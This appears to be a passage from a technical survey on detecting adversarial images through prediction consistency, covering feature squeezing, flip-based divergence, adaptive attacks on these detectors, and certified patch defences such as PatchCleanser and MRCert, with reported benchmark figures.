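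Kalita and Singh's conclusion that stability helps only under a change that someone has already observed and labelled seems slightly too strong. The consistency score has fixed weights, so it needs no labelled noise, and it still beat the margin on noisy images. Someone who knows that a camera produces grainy pictures could compare the prediction for each picture with the prediction for a blurred copy. However, a learned rule for how much weight to give that comparison does not carry over to new conditions.

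The user still has to detect that the pictures are noisy, and stability is not the best tool for that. In the same study, an alarm for damaged data had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on damaged and on undamaged data) of 0.94 with the MSP and 0.72 with the consistency score. But this kind of alarm does not distinguish noise, where a blurred copy helps, from blur, where the check does worse than the margin.

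### Early detectors for adversarial images

An *adversarial* image is one that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify it. The change can also make the network very confident in the wrong class, so researchers looked for signs of attack other than the confidence score.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed removing detail that a classifier does not need and checking whether its output changes. They used three kinds of "squeezer":

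- reducing the number of colour levels
- replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours
- averaging similar patches from a wider area of the image

Handwritten digits show why this works. If a squeezer turns every pixel black or white, a pixel with a brightness of 0.1 becomes black, and it still does if an attacker has raised its brightness to 0.4. Removing the shades of grey lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

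The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities. The total is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if each puts all its probability on a different class. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest total. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only ordinary images, aiming for false alarms on no more than 5% of them. The table shows how the best combination of squeezers did on new images, counting only attacks that had fooled the classifier.

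| Dataset | Attacked images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

The averages cover several attacks, and the detector did worst on two of the older ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of the images from one attack and 55% from the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes, which gentle smoothing cannot undo.

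False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use than they appear in the table, because most images are not attacks. If one ImageNet picture in a thousand were adversarial, the detector would flag about 97 ordinary pictures for every attack it caught.

In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a network's outputs for an image and for its mirror image. Against attacks not designed to evade it, this check had an AUROC of 0.966 on ImageNet, and 0.936 and 0.976 for two CIFAR-10 networks. Zooming in by 5% instead of mirroring the image worked almost as well.

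A mirror flip exposes attacks without smoothing the image. This is probably because the attack depends on an exact pattern of pixels that no longer has the same effect on the network when reversed, while the object in the image still belongs to the same class.

The same divergence was much less useful for detecting ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet its AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.842 for the MSP. When Bahat and colleagues used attacks that made the CIFAR-10 network more confident in the wrong class, the MSP performed at or below chance, while the divergence still detected the attacks.

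### Attacks that ignore the check

Kalita and Singh predicted before their experiments that consistency would detect attacks better than confidence. They used a standard attack on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks. Its *budget* limits how much each pixel can change, so a budget of 2/255 allows a change of two brightness levels out of 255. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones.

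| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, all six copies | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noisy copy only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance from training features | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Drift in internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score beat the MSP in all 42 runs at every budget. It also ranked correct predictions above wrong ones much more reliably when clean and attacked images were mixed, with an AUROC of 0.87 against the MSP's 0.32 at the smallest budget.

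An AUROC of 0.023 means that attacked images almost always had a higher MSP than clean ones. Treating very high confidence as suspicious would have given an AUROC of 0.977 against this attack, but the rule would be impractical because it would also reject the network's most reliable ordinary predictions.

The row for the noisy copy fits the explanation at the start of this section. Adding faint noise does not remove the attacker's changes, so the classifier usually makes the same wrong prediction. The full set of six includes blurring and JPEG compression, which discard fine detail.

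The best score measured drift, which is how far the network's features just before the logits moved between the original image and its altered copies, whether or not the label changed. *GraphRectify* (2026) reviews several other detectors and similarly concludes that activity inside a network contains signs of attack that are missing from its final confidence. At the largest budget, even the distance between an image's features and those of the training images beat the consistency score, and it needs no altered copies.

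The same pattern did not hold for unfamiliar images, which the consistency score detected less well than the MSP. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.841, compared with 0.890 for the MSP. For separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images, the figures were 0.844 and 0.853. The noisy copy alone did slightly better than the MSP on house numbers (0.910), which Kalita and Singh had not predicted.

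Changing the network as well as the view usually helps too, as Lee and Vijayan's tests of STCert on attacked images showed.

### Attackers who know about the check

An attacker who knows that someone will compare two views can look for an image that fools the network in both. The effort this takes varies widely between studies.

Xu and colleagues tried such an attack on their detector for handwritten digits. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change them without limit, though many of the results were unrecognizable or plainly suspicious. When changes were limited to the size researchers usually allow, it succeeded on at most 1%. Randomly varying one squeezer cut the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%, but an attacker who accounted for the variation raised it to about 47%. Xu and colleagues did not run this test on colour photographs.

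On ImageNet, attackers who knew about the basic version of Bahat and colleagues' check evaded it 93% to 100% of the time, with changes too small to see. The researchers then divided the logits by a constant of about 0.15 before the softmax, which makes the divergence depend mainly on the few highest-ranked classes. Evasion fell to between 53% and 84%, and in the best case successful attacks needed about ten times as much distortion as attacks that ignored the check, enough for people to see the changes. This protection did not extend to attackers who would accept any wrong class rather than one in particular, who still succeeded with changes that were hard to notice.

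Kalita and Singh tested an informed attacker, varying how much it emphasized keeping the prediction stable across three levels. The figures below are for four networks at a budget of 4/255.

| Emphasis on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC for detecting attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| Strong | 6% | 0.09 |

When the attack strongly emphasized stability, the attacked images were more stable than clean ones, so the detector failed completely. But 94% of those attacks didn't change the label, so most of the images that escaped detection were harmless. At a budget of 8/255, the success rate fell from 100% to 9%. Moderate emphasis is more worrying in practice, because the attacker kept most of the successes and still made detection much harder.

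Kalita and Singh tried only one form of informed attack and do not claim that their check makes a network secure. *TriScore* (2026) suggests that the trade-off they observed is not a general rule. It describes a three-part detector for unfamiliar images, one part of which measures agreement between an image, its mirror image and a crop covering 90% of it. An informed attacker with a budget of 4/255 fooled the classifier on at least 99.7% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and evaded the detector on 85% to 99%, depending on the network. The detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. The attack was on the whole detector, so the result does not show exactly how much protection agreement gave.

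Classifying an altered copy of an image is no safer than comparing the copy with the original. *DRIFT* (2025) found that informed attackers cut accuracy almost to zero on all four networks tested when the defence was an older one of this kind, such as JPEG compression. With the paper's own filters, a vision transformer classified 61% to 64% of attacked images correctly. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes feature squeezing and similar detectors as heuristics that informed attackers routinely bypass.

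### What a complete set of masks can prove

A stronger result is possible if the attacker can change only one part of the image. An *adversarial patch* is a small area, such as a sticker on a road sign, where the attacker controls every pixel. A defender who covers each part of the image in turn will eventually cover the patch.

Agreement across masked copies of an image can show that an adversarial patch is not the only reason for a network's label. If the network labels the image and every masked copy "stop sign", and one of the masks hides the whole patch, then it gives that label even when the patch is hidden. A few blurs or crops cannot show this, because none of them is certain to remove the whole patch. Masking also does not work for noise or for an attack spread over the whole image, since every masked copy still contains part of the disturbance.

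*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turned this idea into a method that can also recover the right label. It needs a *covering* set of masks, in which at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a patch 32 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image (2% of the image's area), six mask positions along each side give s = 33, so each of the 36 masks is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the image.

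The guarantee applies to any clean image that the network labels correctly under every possible pair of masks, including two masks in the same place. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image:

1. The method classifies 36 copies, each with one mask. On at least one copy the mask hides the patch, so that copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean image and gets the right label. The copies therefore cannot all agree on a wrong label. If they all agree, the method returns their label.
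2. If they disagree, the method takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one and adds every possible second mask. If the original mask on that copy hid the patch, all the results are right, so they agree and the method returns their label. If a copy has a wrong label, at least one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right label. The results then disagree, and the method rejects the wrong label.
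3. If every less common label fails, the method returns the most common one. This must be the right label, because the right label would have passed step 2 if it had been one of the others.

A vision transformer using Xiang and colleagues' defence against adversarial patches classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. For 62.1% of the test images, they could prove that no patch covering 2% of the picture would change the model's correct answer. The proof holds whatever the patch contains, even if the attacker knows the method and the network in full.

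The guarantee also has costs:

- **Computation.** Certifying an image takes 666 runs of the network, one for each pair of masks. Classifying an image takes fewer, because the second round is often unnecessary, but it still averaged 672 milliseconds. With fewer and larger masks it took 79 milliseconds, but the share of certified images fell from about 62% to 44%.
- **Assumptions about the patch.** The defender must choose a maximum size in advance. For a patch half as wide as the image, the method certified only 20.5% of images. On a sample of 500, it certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% against two covering 1% each.
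- **Labels.** To certify an image, one has to know its true class. The 62.1% is a guarantee for a labelled test set, and a user with a new picture does not know whether it belongs to that share.

A defense can certify more images if it only has to detect attacks. With the same masks, an older method called Minority Reports was guaranteed to detect patches on up to 74.3% of ImageNet images. But it returns no label when it raises an alarm, so an attacker could keep it from ever classifying anything.

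*PatchCURE* (2023) extends the method by applying the masks to a network's intermediate features as well as to the image, which reduces the computation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts the method to images with several labels.

### When the mask hides the evidence

Masks can also hide the parts of an image that a network needs to classify it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 pictures of German road signs. Two normally trained networks labelled 98% to 99% of them correctly, but PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% of the pictures for one network and 4.8% for the other.

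Speed limit signs differ from one another only in the number at the centre. For the smaller of the two networks, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, while each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The method certified none of the 651 speed limit signs for this network, because one wrong prediction among the 666 mask pairs prevents certification. The defence also lowered accuracy on signs with real adversarial patches, from 76.1% to 72.8%.

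Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. The certified share rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. Accuracy rose to 80.9% and 85.7% on signs with adversarial patches but fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points on clean signs. A network's predictions may therefore disagree across masked views because of how it was trained, as probably happened when STCert blanked out the background.

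### Certifying an image that already has a patch

A deployed system may receive an image that already contains an adversarial patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier mask-based certificates fail in this case. Without a true label, the natural test is whether the network's prediction for the unmasked image stays the same under every pair of masks. Suppose a clean image passes this test, and an attacker then adds a patch that changes the prediction. The mask that hides the patch restores the clean image's label, so the attacked image fails the test. PatchCleanser can still recover the right label, but the user gets no certificate for it.

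When an image fails the test, MRCert looks for one mask after which adding any three more does not change the predicted label. If it finds one, that mask has probably hidden the adversarial patch. MRCert then returns the label and certifies that it does not depend on a single patch of the assumed size.

Zhou and colleagues added patches to 500 ImageNet images. Of the patched images that fooled the undefended network, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32. PatchCURE certified none of them. On clean images, PatchCURE certified more than MRCert for the larger patch (53.4% versus 39.5%), although both classified about 81% correctly. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

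The proof assumes that the network labels the clean image correctly, so MRCert, like Kalita and Singh's no-flip certificate, can certify a stable mistake.
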